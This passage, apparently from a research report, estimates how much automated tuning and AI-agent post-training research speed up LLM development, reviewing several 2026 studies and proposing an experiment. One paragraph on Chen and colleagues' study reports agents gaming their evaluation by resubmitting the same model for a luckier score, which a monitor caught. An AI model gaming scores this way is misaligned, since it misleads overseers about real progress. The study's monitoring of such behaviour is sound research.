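Random search is a useful yardstick because its success rate is easy to calculate. If a share $F$ of all recipes is good enough, the chance that at least one of $k$ random trials lands among them is $1-(1-F)^k$, as Lourie and colleagues also note in deriving their theory. For a 95% chance of hitting the best 5% of recipes, we need

$$1-0.95^k \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

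which means 59 trials. With 24 trials the chance is 71%, and with 8 it is 34%.

This formula doesn't include the number of settings, so it can make 59 trials seem more effective than they are. "The best 5%" refers to rank, and a recipe in that group can still score well below the optimum. On the quadratic surface from the section on baselines, with the same invented scale of 20 points, the worst recipe in the best 5% is 1 point below the optimum if two settings matter and 6 points below it if five do. Noise can also make the search pick another recipe over the good one it found.

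Knowing the method greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose two settings matter and a person can rule out half the range of each without losing any of the best recipes. The best 5% of the original range then makes up 20% of the smaller one, and 14 trials are enough for a 95% chance of landing in it. Lourie and colleagues similarly advise that tighter ranges speed up the search, provided they still contain the optimum.

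Running trials in parallel saves calendar time without any cleverness. With $m$ sets of hardware, $k$ independent runs of length $T_{\text{run}}$ take $\lceil k/m\rceil\,T_{\text{run}}$, where the brackets mean rounding up. These are the times in hours for 9-hour runs:

| Search | 1 set of hardware | 4 sets | 24 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 24 runs | 216 | 54 | 9 |
| Random search, 59 runs | 531 | 135 | 27 |
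| Adaptive search, 8 runs, one at a time | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Adaptive search, 8 runs in batches of 4 | 72 | 18 | 18 |

An adaptive search uses earlier scores to choose the next recipe, so it has to wait for them. With one set of hardware, the 8-run search is three times as fast as the grid. With 24 sets, the grid uses three times as much compute but finishes in an eighth of the time taken by an adaptive search that tries one recipe at a time. A fair comparison gives people and the automated search the same hardware, because otherwise the measured speedup mostly reflects the difference in hardware.

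### The rest of the project

Tuning is only part of a project. People also collect data, write code, design tests and discuss results. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If tuning takes a share $p$ of the project's time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If tuning takes 30% of the time, removing it entirely makes the project $1/0.7 = 1.43$ times as fast. The 30% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

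| Share of time spent on tuning | Tuning 3 times as fast | Tuning 10 times as fast | Tuning takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

PPO is a real example of the law on a smaller scale. Ivison and colleagues found that more than 95% of training time is spent generating answers from the policy. Everything else takes at most 3 of the 60 hours, so eliminating it would make training at most 1.05 times as fast. Generating answers eight times as fast would cut the total to about 10 hours.

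The relevant share is the fraction of calendar time the project spends waiting for tuning. A nine-day grid search may need only a few hours of anyone's attention, and if the team spends those nine days building its test set, faster tuning won't make the release earlier. Automation can also change this share. A team that can tune in a day may decide to tune for every new dataset, and then it finishes no sooner but may get a better model.

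### Training five times as fast for 0.6 points

Ivison and colleagues sped up the writing of answers by giving the policy more prompts at once. They kept the total number of weight updates the same and measured both time and score:

| Prompts per batch | Answers per prompt | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
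| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |

Going from 64 to 512 prompts made training five times as fast and lowered the score by 0.6 points. The size of the drop is uncertain, because another run with the 64-prompt setup scored 62.2, half a point above the one in this table. The true drop could be close to zero or above 1 point.

Since none of the faster setups scored higher, they used 64 prompts for all their other experiments. An automated search that ranked recipes by final score would have selected 64 prompts too, and so rejected the fivefold speedup. Measured as headroom, switching to the fast setup is worth −0.6 points, but it may be the most valuable change available to a team that needs to try many recipes.

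Such a team can avoid the lower score by comparing recipes with the fast setup and training only the winner with the slow one. A 24-run grid then takes $24\times12+60=348$ hours instead of 1,440, which is 4.1 times as fast. Using an 8-run search in place of the grid cuts the total to 156 hours, which is 9.2 times as fast. Both calculations assume that the recipe that wins with large batches is also best with small batches. That may be false, since the best learning rate often changes with batch size, as it did in the LoRA sweep.

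The fast setup also needed a change to the code. PPO implementations usually compute the token probabilities and value predictions once for the whole batch. With 512 prompts, these were out of date by the time the policy trained on the last answers, and training became severely unstable. Ivison and colleagues fixed this by recomputing the probabilities and predictions for each group of 64. A search that could only change the batch size would have tested only the unstable version and rejected large batches.

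### Final level and efficiency

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes raising the final level and reaching it faster as two objectives that people frequently conflate. It takes the distinction from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with compute. They trained models on math problems with checkable answers and fitted each run with the curve

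$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the score at which the curve flattens out. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A better final model requires a higher $A$. With a lower $C_{\text{mid}}$, training reaches the same score with less compute. A higher $B$ has the same effect for scores past the midpoint.

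Khatri and colleagues started from a basic recipe and found that some choices raised the final level, $A$. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61, and two newer loss functions also raised it considerably. Other choices mainly affected efficiency. For example, letting the model keep writing answers while its weights were being updated led to about the same final level with much less compute.

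They then combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time. The final levels differed by no more than the margin of error, and most of the remaining differences were in efficiency. Even the change in precision, worth 0.09 on the basic recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model with the combined recipe. In this setting, the default gap is much larger than the remaining headroom. People who have already combined the known improvements may have little quality left to gain from these choices, but they can still save compute.

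The saving can be modest. Going back to the older loss function lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. The compute needed to reach 90% of the total gain is $9^{1/B}\,C_{\text{mid}}$, so if the midpoint stayed the same, the older loss would need 1.16 times as much compute.

A choice can also improve one kind of gain at the expense of the other. Take two invented recipes that both start at 0.20 and have $B=2$. The quick one has $A=0.50$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=1{,}000$ GPU-hours, and the slow one has $A=0.60$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}000$:

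| GPU-hours | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

A search that stopped every trial at 2,000 hours would pick the quick recipe, and the final model would score about 0.1 lower. The speedup from switching to the slow recipe depends on the target score. To reach 0.45, the slow recipe needs 2,582 hours and the quick one 2,236, so switching is slower. At a target of 0.49, the slow recipe is 1.7 times as fast. At 0.50, the speedup is infinite because the quick recipe never quite reaches that score.

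Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in real runs. Smaller batches did better at first but then fell behind larger ones. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final level. They recommend fitting the curve to the early part of a run and comparing the predicted values of $A$ rather than the scores so far.

The predicted final level depends on the type of curve fitted. A power law fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, leaving out the earliest part, predicted a final level of 1.0, a perfect score. The curve above predicted 0.645, and the run flattened out near 0.65. Three repeated runs of the combined recipe suggested a margin of error of 0.02 on $A$, or 2 percentage points. The headroom estimated for DPO's numeric settings is about the same size, so it would be hard to detect with this method.

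None of these runs involved preference tuning. The reward came from checking answers, not from a reward model, and there was no KL penalty. In preference tuning, quality can peak and then fall as the policy overoptimizes, which a curve that only rises can't describe. The distinction between final level and efficiency still applies, but someone would have to measure which settings affect each.

### What a point is worth

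When a search finds a better recipe than the experts', we need to estimate how long people would have taken to reach the same score. The simplest way is to divide the gain by people's rate of progress on the same test. If people have been gaining 2 points a month, a 1-point gain equals half a month of progress.

This works badly near a test's maximum, where progress in points slows down even if the models keep improving steadily. Assume, for illustration, that people raise the log-odds of success by 0.1 each month. The same 1-point gain is then worth very different amounts of time:

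| Score before | Score after | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 91% | 1.2 |
| 98% | 99% | 7.0 |

Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose the gain is 1 point, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2. Starting from 50%, the gain is worth between 0 and 0.8 months. Starting from 98%, the upper end of the interval is a score of 100%, which people would never reach at this rate, so the range runs from 0 months with no upper limit. Safety tests on which models already score in the high nineties may be useful for catching a bad recipe, but they are unsuitable for estimating a speedup.

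Score differences can instead be converted into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the *compute-equivalent gain* of an improvement made after pretraining. They score a model with and without the improvement, estimate how much pretraining compute a model without it would need to match the higher score, and divide that by the compute the original model used.

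One of their examples concerns a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to math problems. Training the verifier on feedback about each step of the reasoning, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. Without that change, a model with about 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72% and the smaller one 52%, a difference of 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the improvement is worth

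$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

times the compute. More generally, if $k$ times the compute adds $\Delta$ points, a gain of $g$ points is worth $k^{g/\Delta}$ times the compute. With the same 200 times and 20 points, a 2-point gain is worth a factor of 1.7.

The estimated speedup grows rapidly as $\Delta$ shrinks, because $\Delta$ is in the denominator of an exponent. If 200 times the compute added only 4 points, the same 2-point gain would be equivalent to 14 times the compute, and if it added 1 point, 40,000 times. $\Delta$ is small near a test's maximum score, and also on tests where larger models do no better for other reasons. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning one model on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to 1,700 times the compute on one math benchmark and 5 times on another. They consider some of their estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line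 assumption fails.

Preference tuning is especially prone to this problem. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, the reinforcement-learning stage used about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining, yet raised human preference ratings more than a 130-fold increase in model size did. It brought little or no gain on many ordinary benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues call the preference figure overly optimistic because RLHF directly optimizes for those preferences. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 have a similar bias when GPT-4 supplied the training preferences.

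Even a reliable compute-equivalent gain isn't a speedup in research. A team that can easily buy 1.7 times as much compute saves money by finding a better recipe, but it may not save any time.

### A worked estimate

The two kinds of gain fit into one formula. Let $T$ be the length of a project done by people, $g$ the remaining headroom in points, and $v$ the rate at which people gain points on the same test. To match a recipe that is $g$ points better, people would need $T+g/v$. With $p$ and $s$ as in Amdahl's law, the speedup is

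$$S = \frac{T+g/v}{T\,(1-p+p/s)} = \underbrace{\Big(1+\frac{g}{vT}\Big)}_{\text{better model}}\times\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-p+p/s}}_{\text{same model sooner}}.$$

This favors automation because it assumes that the search both finds the best recipe in the space and saves runs, although finding a better recipe usually takes more runs.

The example is a three-month project that tunes DPO or PPO with fixed data and a fixed reward model. The run counts above give tuning-stage speedups of 2x for an 8-run search with confirmation runs, 3x without them, and 9x if the trial runs also use less compute. The headroom is based on the earlier estimate of 1 to 3 points on AlpacaEval 2, lowered in the low and middle cases to allow for selection bias. The share of time spent on tuning and the rate of progress are assumptions.

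| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of project time spent on tuning ($p$) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Speedup of the tuning stage ($s$) | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Remaining headroom in points ($g$) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| People's progress in points per month ($v$) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Factor for the same model sooner | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2.14 |
| Factor for a better model | 1.04 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| **Combined speedup** | **1.10** | **1.46** | **4.29** |

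The high case requires every assumption to favor automation at once, so it is much less likely than the middle one. To see which assumption matters most, we can start from the middle case and change one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Speedup at its low-case value | Speedup at its high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on tuning | 1.25 | 1.94 |
| Remaining headroom | 1.35 | 1.88 |
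| People's rate of progress | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| Speedup of the tuning stage | 1.37 | 1.59 |

The share of time spent on tuning affects the answer most, followed by headroom. No sweep of preference tuning measures the share of time, but a team can calculate it from its own records by adding up the days the project spent waiting for tuning runs. If the search may also choose or write its training data, the published sweeps put no upper limit on $g$, and therefore none on the combined speedup.

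The rate of progress looks less important only because the table covers a range of just 1 to 4 points a month. On a test where scores are near the maximum, the rate could fall to 0.1 points a month, which would raise the middle case from 1.46 to 5.4 even though the search achieved the same result. An estimate should therefore give the two factors separately as well as their product.

A better search algorithm has the smallest effect in this table. Making the tuning stage nine times as fast, rather than three times, raises the middle case from 1.46 to 1.59, and even instant tuning would raise it only to 1.67.

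## Checking the ceiling against automated searches that have been run

Published sweeps suggest that automated tuning of DPO's numeric settings would add 1 to 3 points to a well-tuned recipe. Reported leads for automated searches are much larger, in one case almost 42 points over the best competing agent. Whether such a lead contradicts the estimate depends on which recipes the search could try, what its developers compared it with, and how much compute each side had.

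### A search over a fixed list of settings

*Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (Chwa, Wu and Lu, 2026) reports the closest test of pure tuning. Its system, AutoPipe, chooses one of six base models and the values of eight settings, three for supervised fine-tuning and five for the reinforcement learning that follows. Each setting has two to four allowed values (the KL coefficient can be 0, 0.05 or 0.1), so there are 34,992 possible recipes. The task is answering biomedical questions, and the search can't change the training data.

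AutoPipe starts from records of earlier runs on other datasets. From these it learns a ranking that gives every recipe $c$ a score $s(c)$ for the new dataset before any training. It then runs Bayesian optimization with a surrogate that predicts only how far the ranking is off. At step $t$, the predicted quality of a recipe is

$$\hat y_t(c) = w_t\,s(c) + b_t + \mu_t(c),$$

where $b_t$ corrects errors that affect all recipes on this dataset equally and $\mu_t(c)$ is the surrogate's correction for one recipe. The weight $w_t$ falls from 1 to 0.7 as results come in. AutoPipe next tries the recipe with the highest predicted quality plus a bonus for uncertainty. To save compute, it stops each trial halfway through supervised fine-tuning and estimates the final score from the training record so far. Only the recipe it finally chooses gets full training.

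Chwa and colleagues held out each of ten datasets in turn, then added an eleventh with questions from an unrelated source. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent and compute in GPU-hours:

| How the recipe was chosen | Score, ten datasets | GPU-hours | Score, eleventh dataset | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, from a description of the task | 30.7 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
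| At random | 36.2 | 4.5 | 45.2 | 0.3 |
| Best recipe on the other datasets | 52.9 | 4.1 | 18.1 | 0.7 |
| Random search | 57.3 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 7.3 |
| AutoPipe | 59.4 | 9.5 | 62.4 | 1.1 |
| RGPE | 59.9 | 75.6 | 62.2 | 9.7 |

RGPE is a Bayesian optimizer that also learns from earlier datasets but trains every trial to the end.

On the ten datasets, copying the recipe that had done best on other datasets gained 70% of what RGPE's recipe gained over a random one. The remaining 7 points are a default gap, since nobody had tuned the copied recipe on the new dataset. On the eleventh dataset, the copied recipe did much worse than a random one, but anyone who checked its score would have tried another.

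Chwa and colleagues didn't include a recipe tuned by experts, so their results don't measure remaining headroom directly. Random search is a reasonable proxy for a patient person with no particular tuning skill, and RGPE beat it by 2.6 points on the ten datasets and 2.7 on the eleventh. The best recipe found anywhere in the study scored 5.2 points more than RGPE's choice on average on the ten datasets, but only 0.5 more on the eleventh. Selection bias probably inflates the 5.2 points, but the study tried only a small part of the recipe space, so even better recipes may exist. A fixed space with this many settings may therefore have somewhat more headroom than the 1 to 3 points estimated for DPO, although some of that headroom could come from choosing between base models of different sizes.

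AutoPipe's clearest advantage is efficiency. Its scores did not differ significantly from RGPE's ($p=0.287$), and it used an eighth of RGPE's compute. It also beat random search by 2.1 points with less than a sixth of the compute. If tuning takes 30% of a project's time, as in the middle case of the speedup estimate, tuning 6.5 times as fast makes the whole project 1.34 times as fast. The saving would be smaller for a team starting from nothing, because the GPU-hour counts exclude the earlier runs that AutoPipe learns from.

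A tuner also has settings of its own. When Chwa and colleagues kept $w_t$ fixed at 1 or 0.7, or let it fall to 0.3, the score on the ten datasets was between 53.0 and 55.0, compared with 59.4 for the schedule they adopted. These losses are larger than the gap between random search and RGPE. The adopted schedule was the best of the four on the same datasets, so 59.4 may be a little too high.

### Agents that start from an untrained model

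*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a much wider choice of training recipes and a much weaker starting point. Each agent gets a pretrained model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It has to find or create the data and write the training code. Pairing each of four small models with each of seven tests gives 28 tasks. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which the model developers' own instruction tuning gained least.

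The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the overall score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The makers' instruction-tuned versions of the same models scored 51.1%. But without further training, the original models scored 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples, so prompting alone could have achieved about two thirds of the best agent's gain.

Many of the untrained models' failures come from formatting. They averaged 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give 25%. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* that when agents improved such models, the early gains typically came from correcting the training and output format. One common fix was to set the end-of-answer token properly so that the model stopped writing. An expert recipe already gets this right, so a search starting from one could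 not gain from fixing it.

Each side had an advantage in the comparison with the official models. The official models' makers used thousands of GPU-hours, but they had to train for chat, reasoning, safety and many languages. Each agent had only ten hours, but it had a single test to improve. On BFCL, a function-calling test, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. The agent averaged only 30.8% on BFCL across the four models, so this was one of its better runs. The win shows how much a model can gain by specializing, but not how much Google could have improved its recipe for a general assistant. Rank and colleagues also count a win on GPQA, by 33% to 31%. With 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference may be chance.

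Later agents did considerably better:

| Agent | Overall score | Share of the gap to the official models closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B | 30.0 | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 72% |

Most of these figures come from *TrainExplorer* (2026). Gao and colleagues report 33.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference of about a point between agents means little.

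In TrainExplorer, one agent lists training strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, and other agents try them, changing one component at a time. When both systems used the same language model, TrainExplorer scored 7.3 points higher than Claude Code. It changed the training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Learning-rate adjustments didn't count as changes. On the smallest model, removing the list of strategies lowered TrainExplorer's score from 37.8 to 32.5, which suggests that a good part of its lead came from trying different methods and data.

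Gao and colleagues improved a search agent, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, by fine-tuning it on records of other agents training models. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0. The share of training runs that bring an improvement also varies widely between agents, at about 21% for GPT-5.5 and 49% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Both results matter for how fast agents search, but they don't measure how much tuning can gain over an expert recipe, since every agent still scores below the official models overall.

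### Separating data from settings

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines an open search for data with a systematic search over recipes. In its method, SRO, a language-model agent first builds a recipe space for the task. The agent finds datasets, proposes ways of mixing them and writes prompts for generating more training data. Rewrite prompts turn existing problems into new ones, and Correction prompts produce corrected answers to problems the model got wrong. The space also includes training settings such as the learning rate.

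The search then repeats a loop. The language model reads a summary of earlier trials and proposes several recipes. A surrogate predicts how each would score in mathematics, coding and science, and SRO trains a model with the recipe expected to extend the frontier most. SRO then adds the new score to the record for the next round. The loop completed between 8 and 17 trials in 20 hours on one GPU.

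Liu and colleagues compared SRO with two other agent systems that had the same hardware, time and language model. These are the averages over six tests:

| Base model | Language model used by the agents | SRO | Best competitor | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.3 | 45.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | GPT-5.4 | 47.5 | 38.4 | 9.1 |
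| Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.8 | 40.8 | 13.0 |

Function calling accounts for 15.5 points of the largest lead, which was 26 points, because SRO scored 93 on that test and the competitor scored 0. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran the search, the same competitor scored 92 on function calling and the overall lead almost disappeared. A lead this large can evidently arise largely because the other agent never got one skill working. The official instruction-tuned models scored 59.7 and 69.5, well above all of these results.

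The ablations don't separate data from numeric settings. Letting the agent design recipes freely, without first building a recipe space, lowered the average score by 10.8 points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger. That version also had no ready-made training workflow, so part of the loss probably comes from the agent having to write its own. Changes to the search algorithm had smaller effects. Choosing trials by the language model's own confidence instead of the surrogate lowered the average by 4.2 and 1.9 points, and replacing the language model's proposals with random ones lowered it by 1.3 and 3.6. Liu and colleagues report no error bars for any of these differences.

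A single run on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, is more informative:

| Step | Best score so far | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| First supervised recipe | 52.4 | |
| Data from Rewrite | 55.5 | 3.1 |
| Data from Correction | 62.2 | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 64.0 | 1.8 |
| Training settings adjusted | 64.6 | 0.6 |

New data account for 80% of the improvement after the first recipe, and the final adjustment of settings accounts for 5%, or one extra problem solved. The order probably matters, because the search tuned settings last, and tuning them first might have helped more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the new data, so the small model was partly learning from a much stronger one. A team that already trains on answers from a strong model would gain less from adding such data.

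Liu and colleagues also ran a search with the data fixed at 5,000 GSM8K training problems. The search covered only eight combinations of learning rate, number of epochs and LoRA size, followed by a stage of reinforcement learning. The two models reached 55.7% and 74.8%, compared with 68.2% and 87.6% for full SRO. Choosing and generating data therefore seems to add about 12 or 13 points.

That estimate is probably too high for the data alone. For both models, the best combination used the highest learning rate, the most epochs and the largest LoRA size in the grid, so a wider grid might have closed part of the gap. Full SRO was not at a ceiling either, because one competing agent reached 79.1% on the smaller model.

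None of SRO's recipes trained on preference pairs. SRO never reached reinforcement learning in the six-test runs, so those scores come from supervised fine-tuning alone.

### Automated researchers against human ideas

Chen and colleagues did compare automated research with human work, and some of their agents used preference tuning. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed could train a small chat model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The score on a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

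$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the chat model's score before the extra training. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Methods that significantly harmed general ability were disqualified, and the agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

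For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea that preserved general ability scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

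Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. They also point out that the agents' score is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above average. There were about four human ideas per failure, and the best of four equally good ideas would score only 1.0 standard deviations above average. Even at the 6.4-hour mark, the agents had probably scored 20 methods or more.

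Chance doesn't fully explain the improvements over the original models. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also mostly did better in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations. However, researchers who could run 150 experiments of their own might have matched these improvements.

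Some agents tried to exploit selection bias. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but Chen and colleagues excluded it from the results.

Most of the agents' changes were outside what a sweep of numeric settings would cover. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. Larger training sets didn't improve scores, and an ablation suggested that the training objective mattered more than the data. This differs from the result of SRO's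 coding run, perhaps because SRO could use data written by a stronger model.

Human expertise didn't help the agents much either. They did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This result applies to failures that benchmarks can measure. Chen and colleagues cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) for the argument that flawed human judgment can miss an automated researcher's errors on tasks that are hard to supervise.

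A smaller study in the same paper comes closer to a comparison with an expert recipe. Chen and colleagues gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5. This early version had received some supervised training on alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

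The experts' recipe was still 7 points better, even though the agent optimized directly for the audit and Anthropic's training had other goals too. The agent came close with only about 2,400 examples in under three days, so it may have reached that level of quality much faster than Anthropic's team did. The paper doesn't report how long the team took to reach 65%, so we can't calculate the speedup.

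### Do these gains refute a low ceiling?

The comparisons differ in almost every respect that matters for the estimate:

| Search | What it could change | What it was compared with | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPipe | base model and eight numeric settings | other automated searches | 9.5 GPU-hours against 62 for random search |
| PostTrainBench agents | data, code, method and settings | untrained and official models | 10 GPU-hours against thousands for official models |
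| SRO | data, mixture, method and settings | other agents | equal, 10 or 20 hours |
| Automated researchers, small models | data, method and settings | human ideas without revision | about 150 scored methods against 4 ideas |
| Automated researcher, Claude Opus 4.8 | data only | Anthropic's production training | about 60 hours against an unreported amount |

A search limited to numeric settings would contradict the estimate if it beat an expert-tuned recipe by clearly more than 3 points. None of these searches had an expert-tuned recipe as its baseline. Their large leads are over untrained models, agents that struggled, or ideas that nobody had tested. In SRO's coding run, where we can follow the gains step by step, adjusting the settings at the end added very little.

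The results don't confirm a low ceiling either. AutoPipe's fixed space contained recipes that appeared to be 5 points better than what a good search found. The agents in the other studies had no reason to stay within a fixed space, and their gains from new data and methods are real improvements for anyone who hasn't already made them. These gains matter even though a sweep over $\beta$ could not have found them, because a team deciding whether to automate its work needs to know what the agent can do with all the choices it will have.

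The evidence therefore fits a low ceiling for tuning numeric settings and a much higher, unknown one for open-ended research. But it also fits a ceiling of about 5 points for numeric settings.

### The missing experiment

To settle this, researchers would need to compare an automated search with skilled people using the same compute. Both sides would start from the same SFT model, preference data, reward model and published default recipe. They would choose from the same settings and ranges, with the same number of runs on the same hardware. A third group of runs would use random search, to show how much of the result depends on skill. To measure headroom and speedup, the researchers would record the best score so far and the hours of human work after each run. They would then retrain each side's final recipe with new seeds and evaluate it on reserved test prompts, including safety tests.

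Suppose the researchers repeat the experiment with four teams, four automated searches and four random searches, and give each 24 runs. That takes 288 runs. Retraining each of the 12 winners on four new seeds adds 48. At one to two GPU-days per run, as in Gorbatovski and colleagues' sweep, the total is 336 to 672 GPU-days, about the size of that project.

Even this might be too small. If the winners from searches of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, four searches per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.4 points. Detecting a 1-point difference again takes 17 searches per group, or 1,224 runs before any retraining. At 30 minutes per run, as in Chen and colleagues' study, that is only about 26 GPU-days. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers, so finding 17 people or teams is also feasible. It would therefore be sensible to start with a small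 model, although the best settings and the headroom might not carry over to a larger one.

One variation would measure the remaining headroom more directly. After their 24 runs, the people hand their best recipe and all their records to an automated search. The search and the people then each do another 24 runs, working separately. If the search improves the recipe by 3 points and the people improve it by 2, automation has added 1 point. Comparing the search only with the handover recipe would overstate that gain as 3 points.

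Repeating the experiment without fixing the data would show how much of the gain depends on the recipe space. People and agents could both select, filter or generate preference pairs, with the same access to stronger models and the same compute limit. If the agent's lead is small when the data is fixed and large when it can change, numeric sweeps are a poor guide to what automation can gain. If both leads are small, people can use new data about as well as agents, and the main benefit of automation would be speed.
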